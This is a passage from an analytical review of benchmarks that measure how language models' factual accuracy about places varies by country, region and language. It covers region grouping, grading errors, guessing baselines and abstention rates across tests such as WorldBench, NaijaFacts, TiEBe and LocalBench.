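| Interior | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The same answers from a model show different gaps depending on how a tester groups the six provinces. The gap is 40 points between the coast and the interior, zero between west, centre and east, and 60 points between the best and worst individual provinces. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, meaning that statistics for areas change depending on where the borders are drawn and how large the areas are.

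Regional scores also depend on how the regions are drawn. The World Bank groups Germany and Tajikistan in one region, Europe and Central Asia, while GPSBench reports Western Europe separately. A low score for Tajikistan would lower the average for the World Bank's region but not for GPSBench's Western Europe. Two studies of the same model could find the same accuracy in every country and still report different regional gaps.

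No set of borders is correct, but a tester can limit bias by choosing the groups before seeing any results or by taking them from an outside body. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), a test of country statistics, used the World Bank's categories partly because neither the model's makers nor the testers had chosen them. This removes the suspicion that someone picked the borders to produce a gap. Those borders may still not suit the question, so reporting two or three groupings, along with scores for the smallest units the sample can support, helps readers judge the choice.

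A second difficulty is that the gap between the best and worst regions' scores is almost always above zero, even if the model knows every region equally well, because some regions will score higher than others by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of seven regions, and the tester asks 100 independent questions about each. The expected gap is about 13.5 percentage points. With 385 questions per region, it is still about 7 points. The expected gap also grows with the number of regions, so a study with twelve regions will tend to report a larger one than a study with four.

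To estimate how large a gap luck would produce, a tester can shuffle the places into random groups of the same sizes as the real regions, calculate the gap between the highest and lowest group results, and repeat this many times. Moayeri and colleagues did this for countries, averaging the gaps from ten random groupings. The average is useful, but the full spread of random gaps is better because it also shows how often luck alone would match the real gap.

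The six provinces can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the gap between the groups averages 16 points. The split between coast and interior gives 40, the largest of the ten. A random split would match it one time in ten, which is not rare enough to meet the usual 5% standard. With six provinces split this way, no result could meet that standard, however large the gap. Shuffling villages instead of provinces could produce a rarer result, but it would exaggerate the evidence because villages in the same province are not independent.

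Almost any grouping by location will show a larger gap than a random one, because neighbouring places tend to have similar scores and random groups scatter them. A gap well above the random level is good evidence that accuracy varies with location, but weaker evidence that the tester's chosen regions are the ones that matter. A stricter test of those regions would compare them with random groups of adjoining provinces.

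### Shared names, spellings and tolerances

An answer can be graded only if it is clear which place the question is about. Many villages in Spanish-speaking countries are called San Isidro, so the question "In which province is San Isidro?" has many correct answers. Repeated names are common in GeoNames.

Jackson and colleagues rewrote ambiguous questions and removed those they could not fix. For example, they added the court and year to a question about which legal case had addressed a point of contract law, which left one answer. For places, the added detail may give the answer away. If a question names the province to show which San Isidro it means, it cannot also ask for the province. Removing every place with a shared name is simple, but it makes the sampling frame less complete in regions where names repeat often. Testers could instead accept the right answer for any place with that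 name, but this makes the questions easier in those same regions.

A country's name can also affect its score. Schwöbel and colleagues added together the model's probabilities for all the names of a country, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", using a list from Wikipedia, instead of grading written replies. They note that a model breaks a long or rare name into several pieces, and that names in many pieces tend to get lower probabilities. According to earlier research they cite, this mainly affects countries with a low GDP. Part of a poor country's low score may therefore come from how the model splits up its name.

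To grade written replies, the tester needs a list of accepted spellings for each place. Many GeoNames entries give only one spelling, and combining two gazetteers to get more is difficult. Wijegunarathna and colleagues report that the widely used gazetteers lack a common standard and often don't link their records of the same place. A careless match could attach a spelling to the wrong village.

A fixed tolerance is rarely a fair way to grade numerical answers. If the tester accepts any population within 1,000 of the recorded one, an answer of 500 counts as correct for every hamlet, even if the model knows nothing about the place. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this by using relative error, which is the difference between the answer and the record divided by the larger of the two. For a town of 20,000, an answer of 25,000 has an error of 0.2 and an answer of 2,000 has an error of 0.9. With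 this measure, the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

Locations raise the same issue. A tolerance of 10 kilometres would include dozens of villages in a crowded part of Bangladesh, and possibly none in the Sahara. The tolerance also can't be finer than the recorded coordinates. If they are as coarse as those Ahlers found for Honduras, a tester who required answers within one kilometre would mark some correct answers wrong.

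### Mistakes in the key and in the marking

An answer key with more errors in one region than in another can by itself create a gap in measured accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in two regions, and the key is wrong for 2% of places in one region and 15% in the other. If the model never repeats the key's mistakes, it scores about 59% and 51%, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the key. If the model learned the key's mistakes, from the same source or one that copied it, the gap would shrink or even reverse.

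Official statistics have milder versions of the problem. Moayeri and colleagues note that the World Bank and the United Nations may publish different figures for the same country, and that some figures change a lot from year to year. A model could give one body's figure exactly and still have an error when graded against the other's. The team averaged figures from the past three years, mainly to include more countries.

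A tester can estimate the answer key's error rate in each region by checking a random sample of its entries against local records. Checking only the answers marked wrong would find more key errors for the same effort, but it would miss cases where the model and the key share a mistake.

Grading also introduces errors, because a program usually does it. Moayeri and colleagues wrote a program to extract a number from each reply, and checked its output by hand. It was right for 98.7% of 945 randomly chosen replies, but for only 93.7% of 825 replies that appeared to have very large errors, so about one in sixteen of those apparent errors came from the program. Grading errors seem to be more common where a model looks worst, which in place tests may well be the regions with the least familiar names.

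Jackson and colleagues compared several language models and marked the answers with the one that agreed best with human markers. A tester comparing regions would need to check this agreement in each region, not just overall. The model may, for example, misjudge whether two spellings refer to the same Burmese village.

### What a good guess would score

A model can correctly name a village's province without any stored facts about the village, by guessing the province with the most villages. This guess would be right 50% of the time in a country with half its villages in one province, but only 2.5% of the time in a country whose villages are split evenly among 40 provinces.

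Suppose a model scores 60% in the first country and 40% in the second. If g is the score from guessing in a given country, a simple correction is (score − g) ÷ (1 − g). This gives 20% for the first country and 38% for the second, so the model knows the second country better despite its lower raw score. The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at the rate g, and it is unfair to a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know.

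Names also make good guesses possible. The ending of a village's name may show the language, and often the country or even the province. A reader who has never heard of Strumpshaw would still place it in England. Such clues are stronger in some regions than in others. A Spanish name could belong to any of about twenty countries, while a Georgian name almost certainly belongs to Georgia.

A tester can measure how well spelling alone predicts location by training a small program on some of the gazetteer's names to predict a village's country or province, then running it on the test places. Its score in each region is the baseline for informed guessing. If a language model scores no higher, the test shows that it can infer location from names but gives no evidence that it has learned about the individual villages.

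### Wrong answers and declined answers

A model that doesn't know a place can make something up, give a vague reply or say that it doesn't know (abstention). Plain accuracy counts all three as failures, but they affect the person asking very differently.

Jackson and colleagues told each model to answer only if it was confident, then sorted the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. They report three figures:

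- accuracy, which is correct replies as a share of all questions
- a "hallucination rate", which is incorrect replies as a share of all the questions the model did not get right
- a net score, which is correct replies minus incorrect ones, as a share of all questions, on a scale from −100 to 100

The leading models differed widely on the second figure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

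Models that know more facts do not tend to guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and had a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore knew more answers but also gave more than three times as many wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the firm's current results, gets 79% right with a net score of 67. It gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

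None of these questions was specifically about places, and a model might guess more or less readily about villages than about contract law. But differences this large would change what a regional gap means. In the table below, two invented models can correctly answer the same questions, 60 out of 100 in region X and 20 out of 100 in region Y. One gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining questions and the other to 4%, the rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon respectively.

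| | Region | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses often | X | 60 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Model that guesses often | Y | 20 | 47 | 33 | −27 |
| Model that rarely guesses | X | 60 | 2 | 38 | 58 |
| Model that rarely guesses | Y | 20 | 3 | 77 | 17 |

Both models have an accuracy gap of 40 points between the regions. The first model answers 67 out of 100 questions about region Y and gets 47 of them wrong. The second usually says that it doesn't know, and is right 20 times out of 23 when it answers. For a coverage audit, whether a model misinforms people about a region or just can't help them may matter more than the accuracy gap.

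Another common shortcut, leaving out unanswered questions, can hide a gap between regions. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 abstentions in one region, and 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions in another. If only answered questions count, it scores 50% in both. Moayeri and colleagues excluded replies from which they could not extract a number, about 11% of the total. This may matter little if such replies are spread evenly across regions, but the share excluded in each region should appear next to the scores.

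The hallucination rate counts a partly correct reply in the denominator but not the numerator, so a vague model looks more reliable. A model can always give a vague reply about a place, such as "in northern Portugal" when asked to locate Canidelo. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate also understates guessing where guesses often succeed, as in the country with half its villages in one province.

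The net score depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Jackson and colleagues add one point for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead loses w points, a model that is right with probability q gains on average by answering only if q is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure under their penalty of 1, or more than 90% sure under a penalty of 9, which might suit questions about where to send an ambulance. They note that a model declining every question would have scored zero and placed fourth of the 36 models they tested. Reporting right and wrong answers separately lets readers apply the penalty that fits their use.

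These counts also depend on instructions and settings. GPSBench requires a final answer on a single line, so models presumably guess more than they would if told to abstain when unsure. A tester could run both versions to see how much a model can recall when pressed and what it does when it may decline. Reasoning effort also has an effect. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort. Newer versions can also behave very differently. In September 2026, the firm found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. A comparison of regions therefore needs the same model version, instructions and effort setting throughout.

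## Tests that compare countries

Tests are easiest to run at the country level. Official bodies publish the same statistics for nearly every country, so a tester can ask the same question about Norway and Niger and check both answers against the same source. Missing places are therefore a much smaller problem than in tests of villages. The drawback is that there are few countries, with only a handful in some regions.

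### WorldBench

Several later studies start from WorldBench, which Moayeri and colleagues built from 11 World Bank statistics. These cover population, GDP, output per worker, unemployment, education spending, maternal deaths, women's seats in parliament, farmland, access to electricity, renewable energy and carbon dioxide emissions. About 202 countries had data for each statistic, which gave 2,225 questions. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Gemini, but 15 were open models with 2.7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

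Each prompt contained a worked example with the same statistic for Switzerland and an instruction to reply with only a number. The score for each answer was the relative error described earlier, |a − b| ÷ max(a, b), where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. An error of 0.5 means that one number is twice the other.

Averaged over all the models and statistics, the error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose with each step down in income, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The differences between individual countries were larger. The 15 countries with the lowest error were all high-income, and 13 of them were in Europe. The 15 with the highest error were all low-income, and their error was nearly three times as high.

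The models did poorly on rich countries too. Even the best model had a mean error of 0.19. The 650 replies that cited the World Bank as their source had a mean error of 0.465, so the citation did not show that the model remembered the figure.

### How much of the gap is knowledge

Several features of the design could produce a gap, or hide one, without any difference in what the models know.

The World Bank's North America region has three members: Bermuda, Canada and the United States. One outlier can therefore shift its average a lot, and Moayeri and colleagues identify Bermuda as one. This doesn't matter much for the main result, because the Europe and Central Asia region, with dozens of members, had almost the same error.

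The averages also leave out the 11% of replies in which the program found no number. Moayeri and colleagues checked 450 of these by hand, and in 85% the model had given no usable answer. If models decline to answer more often for poor countries, dropping these replies makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance (2026)*, which asked for statistics on each country's AI sector, found that most of the countries with the highest refusal rates were in Sub-Saharan Africa.

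Other features probably made the gap look larger. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answers "100%" has an error of about zero there. In a country where 40% of people have electricity, the same answer has an error of 0.6. The errors differ even though the model has shown no knowledge of either country. The Swiss example makes such an answer more likely because it shows the model a rich country's figure just before the question.

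The same absolute error also produces a larger relative error when the numbers are small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the relative error is 0.5. If a country emits 8.0 tonnes and the model answers 8.1, the relative error is about 0.01. Poor countries tend to have very low emissions, and emissions, renewable energy and unemployment were the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. For maternal deaths, the effect raises the relative error for rich countries, because they have the small numbers.

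Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect of the example by rerunning the open models with Colombia or Mali in place of Switzerland. The table shows the mean error with the Swiss and Malian examples.

| Group of countries | Swiss example | Malian example |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.346 | 0.379 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.361 | 0.389 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.420 | 0.429 |
| South Asia | 0.468 | 0.443 |
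| Middle East and North Africa | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.515 | 0.466 |
| High income | 0.382 | 0.412 |
| Low income | 0.537 | 0.479 |

The paper describes the reduction in the gaps as slight, but the gap between high- and low-income countries fell by more than half, from 0.155 to 0.067, and Sub-Saharan Africa was no longer the worst region. With medians, which outliers affect less, the income gap also fell by about half, from 0.265 to 0.126. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from models relying on the example when they don't know the answer. That is still a sign of ignorance, but how much it worsens a country's results depends on how closely the country resembles the one in the example.

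The gap's consistency is the best evidence that it is real. High-income countries had the lowest error in 95% of the models, and low-income countries had the highest in 90%. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and nearly all the gaps were well above those for random groups of countries. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them received the same prompt and scoring, and several were close relatives. Six were Meta's Llama 2 models or Vicuna models built from Llama 2. The ordering by income also held for most of the individual statistics, which is better evidence because the "100%" answer and the small-number effect apply to only some of them.

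The 2023 models were more accurate on statistics for rich countries, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of about two. A country's mean error correlated more strongly with its output per worker (−0.40) than with its population (−0.14).

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* still lists worse recall of facts about lower-income countries as a weakness of general-purpose AI. There does not seem to be a published rerun of WorldBench on 2025 or 2026 models to confirm this directly.

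*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages worked with statistics experts to write the questions, which cover national population and health statistics such as the fertility rate. The team then found the official answers for each country. In English, the models averaged 50% on the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria.

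The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66 to 79% on the American and British questions and 28 or 29% on the Nigerian ones, so their gaps were larger than average. Weaker models had smaller gaps because they also answered fewer of the British and American questions correctly. A model's country of origin made no clear difference. The three American models did no better overall on questions about the United States than on those about the United Kingdom.

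These numbers can't be compared with WorldBench's to see whether the gap has shrunk, because the two tests score answers differently. Afolabi and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the record apart from rounding. If a country's fertility rate is 4.8 and the model answers 4.6, it scores zero in their test but has a relative error of only 0.04 in WorldBench. A model could come much closer to Nigeria's figures than earlier models did and still get most of them wrong in the stricter test.

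The questions are also narrow. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from the report of a single 2024 health survey, so a model that had learned that one report would have done far better. Recent publication could explain part of the low score. Afolabi and colleagues reject this because the models did just as badly on questions from the 2006 census, getting 9.2% right, but only three questions draw on that census. They also argue that prominence online can't explain the gap, since the United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom and the models scored the same on both. But both countries are so well covered in English that the comparison is little evidence about a country with much less coverage.

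Their extension to all 54 African countries shows more about which facts are missing. Claude Opus 5 answered about 120 questions in English on each country. It got 97.7% right on politics, 95.8% on culture and 26.0% on statistics. Overall accuracy ran from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%, but these figures mostly reflect the statistics questions, which made up four fifths of the total.

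Questions about capitals, leaders and landmarks leave little room for a regional gap, so a tester who asked only about these would conclude that a 2026 model knows Africa very well. The label "culture" can mislead here, because the questions under it covered well-known facts. In contrast, the safety report cites an evaluation of everyday culture in which models answered 79% of the questions about the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

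Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the statistics are missing because they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that models learn a fact from passages where the subject and the answer occur together. It doesn't explain why models do better on British and American statistics, many of which also appear in tables. Presumably journalists and others repeat those figures in prose far more often.

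Not every recent test puts poor countries last:

- *Around the World in 24 Hours (2025)* tested knowledge of time and place. Llama 3 70B did best on questions that included African countries, and significantly worse on cities in North America and Oceania. Most African countries have one time zone and never change their clocks, so those questions may simply have been easier.
- *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance (2026)* tested four models on 18 facts about AI policy in 177 countries. Accuracy depended more on which fact the tester asked for, and on what the true value was, than on a general divide between rich and poor countries.
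- *INCLUDE-2.0 (2026)* looked for questions on which 23 models did no better than chance in both English and the local language. These made up 13.6% of the regional questions overall, but 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia. The highest shares of all, however, were for Qatar and Israel, at about 37%, although from far fewer questions.

The last result suggests that national wealth only roughly predicts how well a model answers questions about a country. Ghana and Nigeria still stand out, with more than 5,000 questions each.

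### Events and lists

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of news events rather than official statistics, which are an unusual kind of fact. Its questions come from news articles cited on the Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events for each year from 2015 to April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 17,370 questions in English from these articles, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole. The dataset also includes 6,076 translations into local languages.

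All nine models did much better on some countries than on others. Twelve of the 22 countries were at least 20 percentage points behind the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The mix of years differs between countries, which complicates this comparison because models know little about events after their training ended. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, 78% of the questions concern 2023 or later, compared with 31% for the United States. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only events before 2023. The gaps remained, with nine countries at least 20 points behind and a largest gap of 40 points. The restriction had a greater effect on the comparison between models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o on all events but only 2 points ahead on events before 2023.

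Some countries have few questions about the earlier events. The Democratic Republic of Congo has 31 in English and Papua New Guinea has 34, so chance alone could move either country's score up or down by about 17 points. A gap of 40 points is too large for chance to explain, but the ranking of the low-scoring countries is unreliable.

Wikipedia's lists are also uneven, with 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea. As with places drawn from an encyclopedia, the shorter list probably includes only the best-known events, so the true gap in models' knowledge may be larger than the measured one. The test left out countries with hardly any listed events, many of them in Africa.

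Accuracy was again generally higher for wealthier countries. On the English questions, the rank correlation between a country's GDP and the models' average accuracy was 0.73 for events before 2023, while for population it was 0.15. With only 22 countries, the GDP correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.9.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026) reports results for 34 models on 9,045 questions that each need a list as the answer. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm, a South African award, for best feature between 2017 and 2022. One reply named three of the four winners and added a film that had only been nominated, so it was right about three quarters of the films it listed and included three quarters of the winners. The F1 score combines these two shares and is 75% here.

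Scores were low everywhere. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an average F1 of 36.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with reasoning on. Models consistently did best on questions about South and North America and worst on those about Africa and Asia.

That ranking is weak evidence about continents, because 78% of the questions concern the United States. Most of the rest cover 15 countries, with about 120 questions each. Of the 285 questions about Africa, 240 are about Egypt and South Africa and only three are about Nigeria, so the result for Africa mostly reflects two of its richer and better-documented countries. Brazil accounts for 120 of South America's 180 questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge the American skew, and add that English questions may understate what models know about places documented mainly in other languages.

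Other factual tests are just as lopsided. *Whose Facts Count? (2026)* found that only 8.4% of the items in SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, referred to the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer regions. More than a third of those were about Colombia. An overall score on such a test is weak evidence of what a model knows about most countries.

### The language of the question

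A model might know a fact about Ethiopia but fail to produce it when asked in a particular language, such as English or Amharic. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) tested this with about 800 questions on which country a city, artist, politician or landmark belongs to. The questions were in 13 languages, each standing for one country. The 14 open models tested made far fewer errors when the language matched the country. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the matching language and 9.9% of the time in the others. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 10.0% and 45.8%.

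Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately by language. But their design lets a model guess the country from the language of the question. The right answer to a Nepali question about a Nepali place is always Nepal, so a model that always names the language's country gets every matching question right and every other one wrong. Some of the difference in error rates between matching questions and the others must come from such guessing, but the rates alone don't show how much.

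Some of the errors in other languages came from misread names. Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi it mistook the name for Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil. Models did relatively well in Swahili and Turkish, even though training text contains little of either. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, and names that keep their spelling are easier to recognise.

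Asking in the local language rarely helps in tests where the language doesn't give away the answer. Almeida and colleagues asked their event questions in both English and the main local language of 16 countries. The difference averaged under 3 points for ten of them. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The translation may have caused part of that fall, since DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and also marked the answers. Much of the loss for one model, Qwen2 72B, came from refusals, which were common when the question was not in English.

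Afolabi and colleagues had native speakers write the questions, which avoids poor translation into the Nigerian languages. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on Nigeria fell from 20% in English to 17.5% in Nigerian Pidgin, 15% in Hausa, 13% in Igbo and 11% in Yorùbá. Yorùbá questions about Nigeria had the lowest accuracy of any combination of language and country, but they should have been among the more accurate if the models had stored Nigerian facts in Yorùbá.

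The loss was larger on British and American questions, where accuracy was 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. The team then kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, and accuracy on Nigeria changed by less than 2 points in each language. So the models had no trouble phrasing an answer in Yorùbá, and their errors came from either not knowing the fact or misreading the question. Since they did little better on Nigeria when the questions were in English, most of those errors came from not knowing the fact.

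The size of the language effect depends on the model. When asked about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 lost 14 to 35% of their accuracy, while Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 67 to 88%. Training on Nigerian languages did not supply the missing facts to N-ATLaS, a model with 8 billion parameters that the Nigerian government helped to develop, which got 15% right in English and 8% in Yorùbá. In *MultiGlobeQA (2026)*, a test of reasoning about places, each model tested in all 17 languages scored at most 6.1 points higher in its best language than in its worst.

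The language of a question has a clearer effect when the historical record is disputed. *Same question, different history (2026)* asked who deserves credit for inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. The odds that a model would name a particular claimant were about 80% higher when the question was in the language associated with that person. Newton and the Wright brothers were exceptions, because models named them almost every time in any language. A tester who marks such answers against a single key will find a gap that depends on which country's version the key follows.

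Units have a similar effect. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for the GDP per person of 148 countries in 112 currencies. Every model was most accurate in US dollars, and the large models did worst in the currencies of low-income countries. When they worked step by step, finding the dollar figure and then converting it, the difference between currencies almost disappeared, but the replies became much longer and could cost up to four times as much. WorldBench's GDP questions use dollars, so its gap leaves out the extra error that a person in Eritrea would see when asking for a figure in nakfa.

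### When the model can look things up

One of the 20 WorldBench models, Cohere's Command, could also run with web search. Search cut its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231. The gap in error between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups of countries would give.

This shows that a search tool can remove a gap when the web has the answer for every country. World Bank statistics are close to the ideal case, since the Bank publishes the same indicators for Chad and Canada on pages that a search engine can easily find. The result comes from a single model, and it is weak evidence about facts that the web covers unevenly.

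In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) collected 600 one-sentence news claims, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true. The true claims came from leading news outlets in each region, and the false claims came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. Each model had to label every claim true, false or unclear, and "unclear" counted as wrong. They tested each model alone, then with a tool for reading Wikipedia, and finally with the text of the article that established whether the claim was true. The table gives the percentage of claims labeled correctly.

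| Model | Claims from | Alone | With Wikipedia | With the right article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Global North | 74.7 | 42.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | Global South | 55.3 | 23.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global North | 92.0 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global South | 77.7 | 34.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | Global North | 89.0 | 88.3 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Global South | 75.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 |

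Without any help, the models scored 14 to 19 points higher on claims from the Global North. Coelho and colleagues put Asia-Pacific in the North, although it includes countries from both North and South. Moving it to the South leaves gaps of 14 to 16 points, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice. All three models scored lowest on claims from Africa.

With the right article, the gap was 2 points or less. With Wikipedia, it doubled to 29 points for Claude, grew slightly for Llama and stayed the same for GPT-4o. Only Claude's result clearly supports Coelho and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia widened the gap.

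Wikipedia also lowered overall accuracy because it led to more "unclear" labels. Claude gave 49 of them on its own and 285 with Wikipedia, probably because Wikipedia had no article that confirmed the claim. Of the claims it labelled true or false, it got 92% right in both cases. If Wikipedia has less on news from Africa or Latin America, as its thin coverage of those regions suggests, the model would answer "unclear" more often there, which would widen the gap in the way the table shows. Such a model would be less useful to someone checking a rumour in Nairobi, but not more misleading.

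These models are two years old, and newer ones search far better, but supplying good documents does not always even out the results. In *MultiGlobeQA*, eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income regions than on low-income ones in one test condition, by up to 5.8 points. When the models retrieved records from a database of linked facts, the gap favoured high-income regions for four models and low-income regions for five, by as much as 8.6 points either way. The reference passages that contained the answers were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income regions, so a model given these passages still had less to read about low-income ones.

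## Tests inside one country

The strongest 2026 models tested by Afolabi and colleagues answered about two thirds or more of the questions on American national statistics correctly. But a national figure is an average over many counties, and a model that answers correctly about the country may do poorly on any one county. Official statistics are scarcer for counties and provinces than for countries, so testers also use local newspapers, online forums and public documents. A language model usually writes the questions from these sources, which causes problems that tests built directly on official tables avoid.

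### How LocalBench questions American counties

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties in 49 states, from three kinds of source:

- Official data gave 6,120 questions on 34 indicators, such as the average journey to work, the number of public libraries and the share of cropland that farmers fertilised. Half ask for a figure and half ask how two counties compare.
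- Articles from local news outlets, published between April 2020 and December 2021, gave 4,662.
- Threads in local forums on the website Reddit, from January 2024 to March 2025, gave 4,000.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and Reddit questions, working from one article or thread at a time. One example of a good question in its instructions is which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its contract phase in March 2024. A second model, trained on 473 questions that people had labelled, checked each question against nine criteria. If a question failed, o3 could try up to three more times, and about 5% of the questions were dropped.

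The official-data questions cover only counties with figures for all 34 indicators. Of the more than 3,100 US counties, 681 qualified, and Gao and colleagues drew 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties from those. Statistical agencies often withhold figures based on very small counts, so the rural counties that qualified are probably better documented than most rural counties. Some very dense urban counties may also have dropped out because they have no cropland.

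The other two parts include only counties with a news outlet in the collection or an active forum. About 55% of the news and Reddit questions concern urban counties and 20% concern rural ones, though Gao and colleagues describe the dataset as balanced.

The question labels can also mislead. They come from a scheme for describing local knowledge in *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025). In the "emotional connection" category, 720 of the 838 questions come from official data, such as the share of residents who are Hispanic or Latino. A high score there would mostly show that a model knows census figures, and would be weak evidence that it knows how people feel about where they live.

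### What the scores mean

The models did badly on both kinds of question. The table gives the percentage right for 10 of the 13 set-ups. The last column shows how many numerical questions each model answered at all.

| Model | Narrative questions | Numerical questions | Numerical questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6 | 15.5 | 92.0 |
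| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9 | 3.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3 | 6.6 | 77.0 |

A numerical answer counted as correct only if it was within 2% of the official figure, a rule that is much stricter for some indicators than for others. For the median year in which homeowners moved in, 2% of 2010 is 40 years, so almost any sensible year would pass. If the numerical questions are spread evenly over the 34 indicators, a model with no local knowledge would score about 3% from this indicator alone, roughly what the weakest models scored. The number of libraries, however, has to be exactly right in any county with fewer than 50. Many of the other figures come from the American Community Survey, a sample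 survey whose margin of error in a small county can be wider than 2%, so the grader could mark a true figure wrong.

The rule also makes good estimates look like ignorance. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, on small areas of Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. For census tracts, which are about the size of a neighbourhood, the median error was 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Grok 4.7. The models seem to have been estimating rather than remembering the 2020 count. Their answers were closer to that count than to the survey's figure about 60% of the time, and a simulated guesser with the same typical error and no memory of either figure would be closer to the count 58 to 60% of the time.

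If errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimator with a median error of 15% lands within 2% of the truth about 8% of the time. Most of the stronger models in LocalBench scored between 6 and 13% without search. The two studies measured different quantities, so the match is only suggestive, but a model could score at that level without recalling any county figures, and its estimates could still be useful.

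The numerical scores may also be based on few questions. Every percentage in the two numerical columns matches a whole number of correct answers out of 226 (35 correct is 15.5%, for example), although the dataset has 3,060 questions that ask for a figure. If the models were scored on only 226 questions, a score of 6% could be off by about 3 points either way, and most of the models' ranking would be uncertain.

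GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same numerical accuracy, but GPT-4o declined most of the questions. GPT-4o gave about 34 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 94 for GPT-4.1. Gao and colleagues treat GPT-4o's refusals as a weakness, but for someone who needs a county's figures, a model that declines to answer would be safer than one that gives a wrong figure.

### Whether search helped

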